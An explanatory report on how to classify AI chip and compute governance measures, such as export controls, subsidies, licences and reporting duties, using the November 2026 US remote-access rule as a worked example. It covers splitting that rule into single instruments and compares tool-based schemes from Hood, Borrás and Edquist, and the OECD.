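# Classifying AI compute and chip governance instruments by policy type

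## What is being classified, and what a policy type is

AI compute and chip governance is the set of measures governments use to restrict, subsidise, license or monitor specialised AI chips and the computing power they supply, usually called compute. Classifying these measures means sorting them into categories by written rules. Each item sorted is an instrument, which is one identifiable act of government, such as a licence requirement or a grant scheme. A single law may contain several instruments. Anyone who compares countries, adds up public spending or drafts new rules depends on this sorting, but those who classify instruments do not all mean the same thing by a "type" of policy.

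### From chip to compute

An AI chip is a processor whose circuits suit the arithmetic of neural networks, which is largely the multiplication of matrices (big tables of numbers). AI chips developed from graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first built to render images and which researchers began using to train AI systems around 2010 to 2012. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reserves the term "AI chips" for high-end chips meant for AI work in data centres, which excludes the graphics cards in gaming computers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with notes, instead identifies AI chips by physical features, such as a large amount of high-bandwidth memory (fast memory placed beside the processor) and components specialised for multiplying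 matrices. Its notes add that these features identify only current chips, so a legal definition that relies on them will need revision.

A single chip is of little use for building a leading AI model, so operators wire thousands of them together with fast networking inside a data centre. Rules often use "compute" in two senses side by side. It can mean the number of operations a chip or cluster can perform per second, or the total number of operations used to train a particular model. A 2023 US executive order used both, imposing reporting duties on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and on clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster exactly at the second threshold would take just under twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations at its full rated speed, and longer in practice because clusters do not sustain that speed. The government revoked the order in January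 2025 (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*), but thresholds of this form remain in use elsewhere.

After training a model, its owner also uses compute to run it and answer queries, a step engineers call inference. One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but Sastry and colleagues judged that inference already used most AI compute in 2024 because so many people were sending queries.

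### The supply chain and its points of intervention

The companies that design AI chips mostly do not make them. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) names Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, all American, as the main designers, and describes the chips as the most expensive item in an AI data centre. Other companies fabricate the chips in their own plants. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), following the OECD, calls this the fabless model. The finished processor then goes to a packaging plant, which joins it to its memory, and on to firms that assemble servers. Cloud companies install the servers and rent out the capacity, and model developers are among their largest customers.

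Governments regulate or pay for something at nearly every stage. The market shares in the table are as of July 2026 and come from Akimitsu (2026), *Artificial Intelligence*. The source for most of the recent US measures is Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026.

| Stage | Who supplies it | A measure that applies there |
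|---|---|---|
| Refined minerals | China, about 99% of primary gallium | Chinese export licensing of gallium (2023) and ban on sales to the United States (2024) |
| Chip design | One firm, about 86% of AI accelerators | US presumption that advanced chips from designers without approved status are controlled data-centre chips |
| Chipmaking machines | ASML alone, for the most advanced lithography | US export controls on chipmaking equipment |
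| Fabrication | Taiwan, 92% of leading-edge logic chips | Factory subsidies under the US and EU chips acts |
| Memory and packaging | Three firms for high-bandwidth memory; TSMC, about 90% of advanced packaging | Checks that packaging and testing firms must make before treating a chip as uncontrolled |
| Data centres and cloud | Three firms, 63% of cloud infrastructure | US licences for chips bound for data centres that serve Chinese-headquartered companies |
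| Models | Largest provider, 19% of usage on one platform | EU duties on developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ training operations |

Akimitsu measures each stage with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares. A market with one supplier scores 10,000. Advanced packaging scores 8,100 based on TSMC's 90% share, while cloud infrastructure scores 1,410, below the 1,800 threshold US competition authorities use for a highly concentrated market. Akimitsu argues that competition law can do little about the upstream stages because the dominant suppliers are foreign companies or under the authority of foreign states. That leaves export controls and industrial policy, which partly explains why chip measures so often fall into those two categories.

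*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) points out that one organisation often holds several roles at once, as when a cloud provider also trains models and sells applications. Amazon, for example, works at more than one stage because it designs AI chips and rents out data centres full of them. A rule "on Amazon" could therefore belong in more than one row of the table, so the coder (the person or model that assigns instruments to categories) has to determine which of the company's activities the rule covers.

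### Why compute attracts policy

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why a government that wants to influence AI would target compute before data, algorithms or skilled people. Compute is detectable, because large data centres use a lot of power and are hard to hide. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. The US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Compute is also quantifiable, because officials can count chips and measure their speed. Finally, it comes from the concentrated supply chain just described, so a rule that applies to a handful of firms can cover most of the world's supply.

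Outside researchers have shown that the counting is feasible, at least roughly. In its dataset *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates cumulative world capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a common unit. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. These estimates draw on earnings reports, company disclosures and press accounts, and the conversion to H100s uses each chip's peak speed, which may not match its performance on real work.

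Counting operations is harder than counting chips. According to Ansari, no authority in the EU, the United States or the United Kingdom can independently check how much compute a developer used for a training run, so regulators rely on what the developer reports. Training compute has also become a weaker guide to what a model can do. According to Epoch AI, when EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training (the first and longest phase) made up 90 to 99% of training compute, and more of it reliably meant a stronger model. Developers now get much of their improvement from later phases and from other methods that the rules often don't count. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reported that most of the models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took no more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Specialised systems can matter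 with far less compute. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level and took fewer than 10²³ operations.

Chips can still be counted, but for these reasons a count is weaker evidence of capability. A rule that limits how many chips a buyer receives needs only the count, while a rule that singles out dangerous models by their training compute also relies on the inference from count to capability. It therefore helps to record which quantity an instrument measures.

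### Four familiar kinds of measure

Four names cover most of what governments do in this field.

An export control forbids sending listed goods, software or technology abroad, or giving foreign parties access to them, without government permission. Since November 2026, for instance, US exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the customer qualifies as US-headquartered.

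A compute subsidy is public money, tax relief or publicly owned capacity that lowers the cost of making AI chips or using compute. For example, in October 2026 the US Department of Commerce agreed to redirect up to $955 million of an existing award towards two GlobalFoundries chip factories, in New York and Vermont (Semiconductor Today, *GlobalFoundries’ CHIPS Program award amended to support $5bn investment*).

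Licensing requires approval before an activity can take place. Under a US policy published in January (Federal Register, 2026), officials review some AI chip exports case by case, and the applicant must certify, among other things, that the sale will not delay orders from American customers.

A reporting requirement obliges someone to give the authorities information, but not to get their permission before acting. For example, the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models above its threshold to report serious incidents.

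These names are convenient, but they overlap, so they do not form a classification. The November rule is an export control that works through licences, and its exclusion for US-headquartered customers requires the exporter to report. A coder could correctly file parts of it under three of the four names. "Export control" describes the restricted activity, while "licensing" and "reporting" describe devices that a government can use on exports or on anything else.

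### Tool, aim, target and effect

The overlap comes from an ambiguity in the phrase "policy type", which can refer to an instrument's tool, aim, target or effect. The tool is the means the instrument uses, such as a prohibition, a licence, money or information. The aim is the purpose it is meant to serve, as far as its text or the record shows. The target is what it applies to, which here may be a chip, a data centre, a cloud customer or a model developer. The effect is what it does in practice, whether or not anyone intended it. Even the GlobalFoundries award, a grant for chip factories and one of the simplest measures in the field, receives a different label under each.

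Classified by policy tool, the award is a grant and belongs with every other payment from the state to a firm. A coder can assign that label in a minute, and two coders would rarely disagree on it. The label also groups the award with grants for hospitals or wheat.

The aim is to expand domestic manufacturing of technologies that communications networks and data centres increasingly need. Most coders would call that industrial policy, meaning public action to change which activities an economy specialises in. Others might call it security, stressing the need to keep critical supplies at home. Official statements seldom settle such questions, since governments like to claim several purposes at once. In its press release for the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export control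 agency, says in one sentence that it is committed both to the worldwide adoption of American technology and to keeping sensitive technology from uses that threaten national security. If a scheme allows only one aim per instrument, the coder has to choose between them.

The target is a chip factory, so the award belongs at the fabrication stage. It is less clear whether the award belongs in a collection of *AI* chip measures. The money supports silicon photonics, which moves data as light, and silicon-germanium chips. Data centres need such parts, but they are not the processors that train models. The award would fit in a collection that covered everything inside an AI data centre, but not in one limited to AI processors.

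The award's effect is the hardest to state, because it is the difference between what GlobalFoundries builds and what it would have built anyway. The company has agreed to raise its investment in the two sites to $5 billion, but no document from October 2026 can contain that difference. An economist might expect new domestic capacity and a foreign competitor might expect lost sales. Both could be right, but each would be classifying the award by a forecast.

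A coder also can't infer a policy's effects from the tool it uses, because the same tool works differently at different points in the supply chain. Akimitsu shows this with a standard result from cost theory. If an input accounts for a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by about θ%. If gallium made up a thousandth of the cost of a chip, doubling its price would raise the chip's cost by only 0.1%. A tax on gallium exports would then barely affect a chipmaker, while a refusal to license them could stop production.

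So the same award is a grant (its tool), industrial policy (its aim), a fabrication measure (its target) and a probable but unmeasured addition to domestic capacity (its effect). None of these labels is wrong, but they need different evidence. A coder can usually find the tool and the target in the legal text, but has to interpret the record to identify the aim and wait for research on the effect.

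### Who uses the labels, and what goes wrong

Statistical bodies need categories that they can add up, but they start with little data. The OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence*, a guide for governments on planning their supply of compute, found that no country had data on its national AI compute capacity or a targeted plan for it. Spending totals can also be inflated by double counting. The GlobalFoundries amendment moved up to $955 million within an existing award and left the total unchanged, so an office that logs each announcement as a new subsidy would count the same money twice.

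Trade monitors want to know which measures favour domestic firms over foreign ones, so their classification should group grants with tax credits that have the same effect on competitors. A legislator wants to see what the law already requires and of whom. If a legislator asks whether a country has "reporting requirements for AI", a list sorted by tool would show both the EU's duty to report serious incidents and the US exporter's duty to report chip shipments, though the first concerns harm from models and the second helps officials track chips. Someone reading only the totals might conclude that the two jurisdictions had adopted similar policies.

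The problem arises when researchers test whether a kind of policy works. If a study classifies measures as "capacity-building" because they built capacity, it cannot test whether capacity-building measures succeed, because they succeed by definition. The study must first classify measures by tool, aim or target, and then measure their effects.

Even careful authors mix different meanings of "policy type". Sastry and colleagues list four things governments already do with compute: invest in domestic capacity, subsidise access, impose export controls and set reporting thresholds. The National AI Research Resource, a US programme that gives researchers computing time, appears under the first two headings because it is public infrastructure that adds to the country's capacity and also widens academics' access. This overlap does no harm in a survey paper, but in a database the programme would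 be counted twice, or two coders would file it under different headings while both following the codebook.

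## Splitting a law or programme into single instruments

Before assigning any category, a coder has to decide what counts as one item, and this decision affects every later total. If one government publishes a single long rule and another publishes the same provisions as four short ones, a database that counts documents will show the second government as four times as active.

### Units in existing databases

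The OECD and the European Commission survey governments every two years about science, technology and innovation policy, and usually record whole programmes. *Overarching analysis of the 2025 EC-OECD STIP Survey data* (Tomoe, Howoldt and colleagues, 2025) defines a "policy initiative" as a public action that pursues goals in this field, is meant to change how people or organisations in the innovation system behave, and runs continuously or for some minimum time, which excludes one-off events. The database lists each initiative's instruments under it, so a national compute programme that offers both grants and free machine time would be one initiative with two instruments.

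The collection now holds 8,700 initiatives from 64 countries and territories, and the median country has 114. Officials write the entries, and Tomoe and colleagues warn that initiatives vary in scope and scale. One ministry might enter its whole AI strategy as a single initiative while another enters every fund separately, so a country with 150 entries is not necessarily doing more than a country with 80.

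Global Trade Alert's *New Industrial Policy Observatory (NIPO)* (2026), a database of selective industrial policy since 2009, distinguishes three levels: strategies and plans, the policies and regulations that implement them, and interventions aimed at a firm or sector, such as a single subsidy award. The GlobalFoundries award is an intervention, and the grant programme that funds it is a policy. With these levels, users can trace a plan to the payments that came out of it. But the levels have to be counted separately. A programme that has paid twenty firms appears as one policy and twenty awards, and adding these to get twenty-one measures would count the same money twice.

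AGORA, an archive of AI laws and standards, builds its records from legal documents. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, by Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, describes how annotators handle "packages", large acts with some AI provisions among much unrelated material. The usual example is the annual US defence authorisation act. Annotators extract the AI portions by section or subsection and give each its own record. AGORA calls every record an "instrument", a broader use of the word than this report's, since a single record can still contain a licence, a fine and a reporting duty.

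A law that is entirely about AI can stay in one piece however long it is, because it doesn't count as a package. Annotators decide whether each of 77 codes applies anywhere in it. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that in a long law it may be unclear which passage justifies which code, and by July 2024 their annotators had started tagging some laws section by section. The problem grows quickly with the number of codes. A law tagged with three tools and four targets has twelve possible pairings, and the tags don't show which of them the law contains.

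Most questions about chip policy concern who must do what, so the best unit to code is the single instrument, meaning one tool applied to one target under one legal duty. The coder can record the parent document and programme in separate fields, which lets users group the records later to count laws or programmes. Splitting a combined record later would require going back to the text.

### The November 2026 rule, part by part

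The US Commerce Department's interim final rule of November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), describes four changes in its summary but lists only three in its background section, which leaves out the one on chip fabrication. A coder therefore has to work from the rule's provisions to split it into instruments.

News reports are an even riskier source. The rule's control covers data centres "wherever located" and depends on where their customers are headquartered, but Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported that the rule restricts sales to data centres in countries under US arms embargoes. A coder who relied on the article would record the wrong target and miss the central case, a data centre in a third country that rents chips to a Chinese company.

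That control is the first instrument. An exporter needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. Morrison Foerster give the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a US measure of chip speed, added up across data centres that are networked to work as a whole. An H100 rates at just under 16,000, so the threshold equals about 760 of them. Whoever holds the chips after the sale also needs a licence if the data centre starts serving such customers above the threshold.

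The control on remote access is a new instrument rather than an amendment, because remote access of this kind had not needed a licence before, although BIS describes it in the rule as "a logical extension of existing controls". The agency advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export regulations, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

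The second instrument is the licence requirement for chips sent to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. It uses the same tool as the data-centre control but depends on the destination, so the two cover different transactions. A shipment to a Brazilian data centre with only Brazilian customers needs a licence only under the five-country requirement, while a shipment to a Japanese data centre that rents enough compute to a Chinese company needs one only under the data-centre control.

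The exclusion for US-headquartered customers, which is conditional on reporting, also covers foreign companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026), the data-centre control has a similar exclusion, also conditional on reporting, for compute used exclusively for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or posts to show people.

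The trade journalist 이 (2026) explains the fabrication change in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*. A foundry or packaging company that makes a logic chip on a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or a finer one, must presume that the chip is a controlled AI chip and needs a licence. There were three ways to overcome the presumption: the chip's designer could hold approved status from the US government, the foundry could verify the chip itself, or one of 24 approved packaging companies could confirm that the chip had fewer transistors than a set limit, normally 30 billion. The November rule leaves only the approved-designer route for designers based in China, Russia and other countries of concern, or in the five added countries. The foundry or packager bears the legal duty, but the designer may lose the business, so the record needs a field for each party.

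This part changes a presumption that the Bureau of Industry and Security created in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), so it is a new version of an existing instrument. Finally, the rule repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 framework for licensing advanced chips worldwide.

| Part of the rule | Tool | Target | Start date | Record it as |
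|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre control | Licence | Chips for data centres serving companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau above 12 million TPP | 19 November 2026, with 90 days for existing services | New instrument |
| Five-country requirement | Licence | Chips sent to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand | 19 November 2026 | New instrument |
| Exclusion for US-headquartered customers | Report in place of a licence | Shipments to those customers in the five countries | 19 November 2026 | Condition of the five-country requirement |
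| Foundry and packaging change | Presumption that leads to a licence | Foundries and packagers handling chips from designers in listed countries | 19 November 2026 | Amendment |
| Repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule | Withdrawal of controls | Worldwide chip exports and some AI model weights | 19 November 2026 | End date on earlier records |

The number of instruments in the rule depends heavily on what counts as one. The rule is a single document, but its summary lists four changes, its background section lists three, and it amends ten parts of the Code of Federal Regulations. In a database with a separate record for each affected country, the five-country requirement alone would be five measures. Counting the two licence requirements, two exclusions, two reporting conditions, the fabrication change and the repeal separately would give eight.

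If each instrument is counted separately, the rule adds two, amends one and ends several others. To count the restrictions in force, a study should add the two new instruments and subtract those the repeal ended. A study of how often governments change their rules could reasonably count four changes, treating the repeal as one.

### When to split

Two provisions should get separate records if they differ in tool, target, legal duty or start date, and if each would still work without the other. The second condition is needed because almost any two sentences in a law differ in some way. For example, the data-centre control would still work without the five-country requirement, but the exclusion for US-headquartered customers would not, because it exempts them from that requirement.

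A chips act that offers factories both a grant and a tax credit contains two instruments, because the tools differ. A law that makes cloud providers report their large customers and model developers report their training runs also contains two, because the targets differ and are at different stages of the supply chain. A difference in legal duty can be less obvious. Record-keeping is a separate instrument if exporters must keep records of all chip sales whether or not they need a licence, but it is part of the licence if they must keep records only as a term of that licence.

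If an act introduces reporting this year and licensing next year, the coder should split it into two instruments. A grace period only adds a second date to the record. Data centres that already served the restricted customers have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, but it is the same licence that applies to everybody else, so the number of instruments stays the same.

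Section numbers don't justify a split, because they reflect how lawyers organise a code. A single duty with a list of countries is still one instrument, though the coder should store the countries separately so that others can analyse them. Definitions and penalties belong to the duty they support. The customer checks that the November rule requires from data centres, foundries and exporters belong to the new control, because the rule describes them as part of complying with it.

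The reporting condition for US-headquartered customers is harder to classify. On its own it would be a reporting requirement, but the exclusion applies only "provided certain reporting requirements are met", so an exporter who fails to report is again subject to the licence requirement. That is a good reason to record the exclusion and its condition as one instrument and give the condition its own tool code. Anyone searching for reporting duties can then find the condition, and it doesn't add to the number of instruments. Coders could instead record the two separately, as long as they treat the recommender-system condition the same way.

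### Amendments, announcements and exemptions

Nearly every US chip control amends the same export regulations, so the word "amending" in a document is little help in judging whether it contains anything new. The coder has to compare the duties before and after the amendment.

A coder working through official documents in order could log one licence requirement as three separate restrictions. In November 2023 the agency began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to companies with Chinese headquarters or parent companies, even when the recipient was in another country. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* says that the AI Diffusion Rule moved part of this requirement out of its original section in January 2025. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) reports that guidance in May 2026 confirmed the requirement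 was still in force.

Suspensions also cause double counting. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security published a rule extending some export controls to affiliates of listed companies. It suspended the rule that November for a year, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. These three documents concern one instrument, which has been inactive since November 2025. Classifiers can avoid this error by giving each instrument a permanent identifier and a dated history of its status and wording. The usual sign of double counting is a group of records with overlapping text or legal citations and no new duty in the later ones.

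Announcements also inflate totals. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the November rule is dated 15 November, four days before the rule took effect. EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) noted that the text then on display left the publication date blank, so nobody could yet tell when the 90 days would begin. The coder should have entered the rule as announced, left the start date empty and filled it in on the 19th. Global Trade Alert includes both announced and implemented measures in NIPO and tracks whether they remain in force, so users who want only active measures must filter for them.

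Some announcements never become measures. In the November rule, the department warns that it may restrict imports or tighten licensing for countries that tolerate evasion, but this warning creates no duty for anyone. AGORA's annotators would leave it out because their instructions are to code only operative text. Records that have neither a legal citation nor a start date, or whose only source is a press release, are worth rechecking.

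Coding an exemption separately can make a tightening look like a loosening. A coder who enters the exclusion for US-headquartered customers on its own may label it a liberalisation, since it lets some exporters avoid a licence. But the five-country requirement it softens was also new. The day before, an exporter could in practice send chips to an American company's data centre in Malaysia without a licence or a report, because the agency was not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. The exporter now has to report, which slightly increases its burden. Coders can spot this mistake by looking for a tightening and a loosening with the same date and source document.

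The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, moved licence applications for certain chips bound for China from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. This made an existing licence requirement easier to satisfy, so the coder should record an amendment and mark its direction as loosening.

The record of a repeal should distinguish the end of enforcement from the end of the law. The agency announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but did not formally rescind it until November 2026. Logging both events as liberalisations would count one withdrawal twice. The rule's legal end date is 19 November 2026, and its status from May 2025 until then is "in law, not enforced".

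Even that end date doesn't apply to the whole rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) combined changes to chip controls with a new control on model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. According to Morrison Foerster, the repeal removed the classification for model weights and several licence exceptions. It kept an exception for manufacturing advanced chips, along with the worldwide scope of the provision that applies US controls to certain foreign-made chips. If a coder entered the framework as one record in January 2025, that record is now wrong whether it is closed or left open. If the coder had split the framework into separate records, they could close only the repealed parts.

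## Choosing categories by tool: innovation-policy and trade-policy schemes

Once each record has one tool, one target and one duty, the coder can assign categories. Schemes that sort by tool are a good starting point because the coder can usually find the tool in the legal text, whereas classifying by motive depends on how the coder interprets the record.

Political scientists have drawn up such schemes since the 1960s. Martin (2015), in *R&D Policy Instruments*, separates short lists, which name a few basic kinds such as "carrots" and "sticks", from long lists, which try to include every instrument. Coders should agree more easily when using a short list, but each of its categories covers very different measures. Martin also found little contact between the political science literature and research policy, which may be why the innovation databases developed their own long lists.

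### Hood's four government resources

One of the most widely used short lists of tool categories comes from the political scientist Christopher Hood, who in 1983 identified four resources a government can use when it wants to change something. *The Policy Instrument Approaches* (2017), a short guide from the International Public Policy Association (IPPA), defines them as follows. Nodality is a position at the centre of social and information networks. Authority is the legal power to command or prohibit. Treasure is money, or anything a government can exchange like money. Organisation is a stock of people, skills, land and equipment.

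Chip policy uses all four types of tool. US officials used nodality in May 2026 when they issued guidance confirming that an older licence requirement was still in force, which informed exporters without changing their duties. A licence requirement uses authority, the GlobalFoundries award uses treasure, and a state-run supercomputer for researchers uses organisation.

A government can use each resource to gather information as well as to change behaviour. The 2007 edition of the book, by Hood and Helen Margetts, treats these two uses separately. Its heading for gathering information by authority is "requisitions", according to the contents list on the bookselling site TextbookRush. Reporting requirements, such as the EU's duty to report serious incidents, clearly belong there. With a chip export licence, a government mainly uses authority to change behaviour, although the application also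 gives it information.

Hood's list is useful for identifying what a government needs in order to act. A ministry with plenty of legal power but no engineers can require licences, but it will struggle to run a supercomputer. The list is much less useful for telling chip controls apart, because a coder who applied it to the November 2026 rule would give the same label, "authority", to the data-centre control, the five-country requirement, the exclusion with its reporting condition and the foundry presumption.

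Later scholars tried to fix this by adding a second dimension to the four resources. Martin mentions two such dimensions. One is whether an instrument is positive or negative, which would at least separate a licence requirement from an exemption. The other is whether it is substantive, acting on society directly, or procedural, acting on how policy gets made. Martin also quotes a definition of policy instruments that includes deliberately limiting state resources as well as using them. Under that definition, the repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule is also an instrument, and the coder would need to mark it "withdrawn" or "loosened" to distinguish it from a new restriction.

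### Regulatory, economic and soft instruments

Another short list sorts instruments by how the government tries to get people to comply. *The Choice of Innovation Policy Instruments* (Borrás and Edquist, 2013) applies this division, commonly known as sticks, carrots and sermons, to innovation policy.

Regulatory instruments are binding rules on what people may do, usually backed by the threat of fines or loss of rights. Economic and financial instruments change what an activity costs or pays, in cash or in kind. Soft instruments are voluntary measures such as recommendations, codes of conduct, information campaigns, and agreements between public bodies and companies.

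Calling economic instruments "carrots" is slightly misleading, because Borrás and Edquist also include disincentives. A tax on chip exports would therefore be an economic instrument, even though the exporter would experience it as a stick. The distinction between economic instruments and regulation is worth keeping because a tax and a refused licence can have very different effects, as with gallium. A fine for exporting without a licence, however, belongs with the regulation because it enforces a prohibition.

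The two short lists also classify public computing differently. If a state gives researchers free time on its own machines, that counts as organisation under Hood's categories but as an economic instrument provided in kind under Borrás and Edquist's. Both classifications are valid, and a coder needs Hood's distinction only when measuring how much compute the state operates rather than how much support researchers get.

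Borrás and Edquist's three-part scheme is best at separating compulsory measures from voluntary ones. The G7 has a voluntary reporting framework for organisations that develop advanced AI, while the EU makes incident reports compulsory. A database search for "reporting" would find both, but only the EU measure exposes a developer to penalties. Under the scheme, the G7 framework would be a soft instrument and the EU duty a regulatory one.

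Contracts are harder to classify. Borrás and Edquist list contractual relations and public-private partnerships among the soft instruments because companies enter them voluntarily. The GlobalFoundries award is also an agreement, so a coder who applied that list literally could classify an award of nearly a billion dollars as persuasion. A codebook can prevent this by classifying any instrument that transfers public money or public capacity as economic.

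Borrás and Edquist's definition of innovation policy is also hard to apply because it depends on effects, which take years to establish. It covers all actions by public organisations that influence innovation, even unintentionally. Their example is an environmental rule that bans a polluting substance and so makes firms look for substitutes. By the same reasoning, an export control is innovation policy if it pushes a foreign company to design its own chips, even if its drafters wanted the opposite. The three categories within the field sort instruments by tool, so a coder can still use them but should probably decide what to include on other grounds.

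Researchers have begun to use these lists for AI. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) discusses Hood's resources and the three-part division, then compares the objectives of national AI strategies with the instruments meant to achieve them. It reports that ethical objectives often lack matching regulation. This comparison requires the tool and the aim to be in separate fields. The finding is weak evidence because the paper gives its sample only as "15-20" strategies.

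### Supply, demand and orientation

Innovation scholars often also divide policy instruments by whether they act on the supply of innovation or the demand for it. A research grant acts on supply by making it cheaper to develop something new. Public procurement acts on demand, for instance when an agency orders a product that doesn't exist yet and a company has to invent it. Borrás and Edquist thought that governments relied too heavily on supply-side instruments, so counting a country's instruments of each type can show whether it still does.

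*Innovation policy* (Edler and Fagerberg, 2017) sorts fifteen instruments by whether they act on supply or demand, and grades each instrument's relevance to both as major, moderate or minor. Eight act mostly on supply, including tax incentives for research, direct support to firms, and training. Procurement acts mostly on demand. Regulation, standards, prizes and technology foresight are graded moderate on both, so the division is of almost no use for classifying regulation, which makes up much of chip policy.

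The division between supply and demand can also mislead a coder who forgets that Edler and Fagerberg mean the supply of innovation, not of chips. A voucher that lets a university rent computing time for research adds to the demand for compute but supports the supply of innovation. Two coders could confidently give that voucher opposite labels. A codebook that uses this division should therefore always name the product or activity, as in "supply of chips" or "demand for compute".

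In the same paper, Edler and Fagerberg also classify policies by aim rather than by tool, as mission-oriented, invention-oriented or system-oriented. Mission-oriented policies seek a working solution to a specific problem on the political agenda, so they have to cover everything from the idea to its use. Defence programmes are the oldest example, and the internet came out of one. Invention-oriented policies pay for research and leave the use of the results to the market. System-oriented policies try to repair the connections and capabilities that innovation depends on, such as links between universities and firms.

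These categories describe a policy's orientation and are independent of the tool. A government could give an invention-oriented grant for basic research on optical chips, a system-oriented grant for a centre where universities and foundries test designs together, and a mission-oriented grant for a secure processor that the military needs. A database therefore needs a separate field for orientation. If it had a single "type" field with "grant" and "mission-oriented" as alternatives, the person coding the military processor grant would have to leave out one correct answer.

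The labels are also associated with particular theories. Economists justified invention-oriented policy as a response to market failure, because firms invest less in new knowledge than would be good for society when others can copy it cheaply. System-oriented policy grew out of later work on national innovation systems. Edler and Fagerberg point out that many of the policies existed long before the theories that now justify them. Labelling a programme "invention-oriented" therefore describes which phase it pays for, but doesn't show that its designers were thinking of market failure.

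### The OECD and European Commission list

The OECD and European Commission survey has the longest of the innovation lists. In the consultation text for the 2025 edition, the OECD (2024) listed 28 types of instrument in five categories.

| Category | Types | Examples from the list | A compute measure that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 8 | Strategies and plans; oversight and ethics bodies; standards and certification | A national compute strategy |
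| Direct financial support | 9 | Grants for business research and innovation; procurement programmes; equity financing | A research grant to a chip designer |
| Indirect financial support | 3 | Tax relief for firms; tax relief for individuals; debt guarantees | A research tax credit for a chip company |
| Collaborative infrastructures | 3 | Networking platforms; research and technical infrastructures; access to datasets | A public supercomputer for scientists |
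| Guidance, regulation and incentives | 5 | Science and technology regulation and soft law; intellectual property rules; prizes | A law on AI models |

The OECD designed the list to be easy to use in a questionnaire and to capture what countries had reported before, and it notes that "many other classifications are possible". The categories are a little untidy. Prizes are money, but the OECD groups them with regulation, so a total for the two financial categories omits them. It puts standards under governance, along with strategies and advisory councils.

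The scheme is strongest on financial support. Twelve of its 28 types cover it, and they separate grants to universities from grants to firms, and loans from equity stakes. Tomoe and colleagues report that 81% of initiatives in the 2025 edition included an estimate of yearly spending, up from 74% in 2023. No other scheme described here offers as much detail for comparing how governments pay for research computing.

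Regulation gets far less detail. One type, "science and technology regulation and soft law", covers laws, rules, guidelines and other policies on new technologies. Its examples include the EU's data protection law and scientific codes of conduct, so it doesn't separate binding laws from voluntary codes, the distinction Borrás and Edquist put first. The OECD's newer tool for AI policies, the Policy Navigator, partly makes up for this with a separate filter for whether an initiative is binding. According to *Introducing the OECD.AI Policy Navigator*, the tool replaced an earlier AI policy database.

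The survey also has a field for whom each initiative addresses, labelled "direct beneficiaries (target group)". The label suits a grant but does not fit a licence requirement well, since the exporter who has to apply is a target and hardly a beneficiary. The options include firms of every size and age, researchers, teachers and private investors, but no foreign buyers or users. A coder could enter the US exporter in the November rule as a large firm, but would have no option for the Chinese-headquartered customer on whom the control depends.

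Finer detail used to come from design facets, which are follow-up questions about each instrument. The facets for oversight bodies, for example, cover the challenges a body addresses, with options that include risks to human safety, security and dual-use technologies. The scheme therefore records safety as a detail about a public body, and measures aimed at safety fit the main list poorly. In the same consultation, the OECD proposed dropping 66 of its 117 facets because analysts rarely used them and officials had to spend time filling them in.

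### Export controls in the survey

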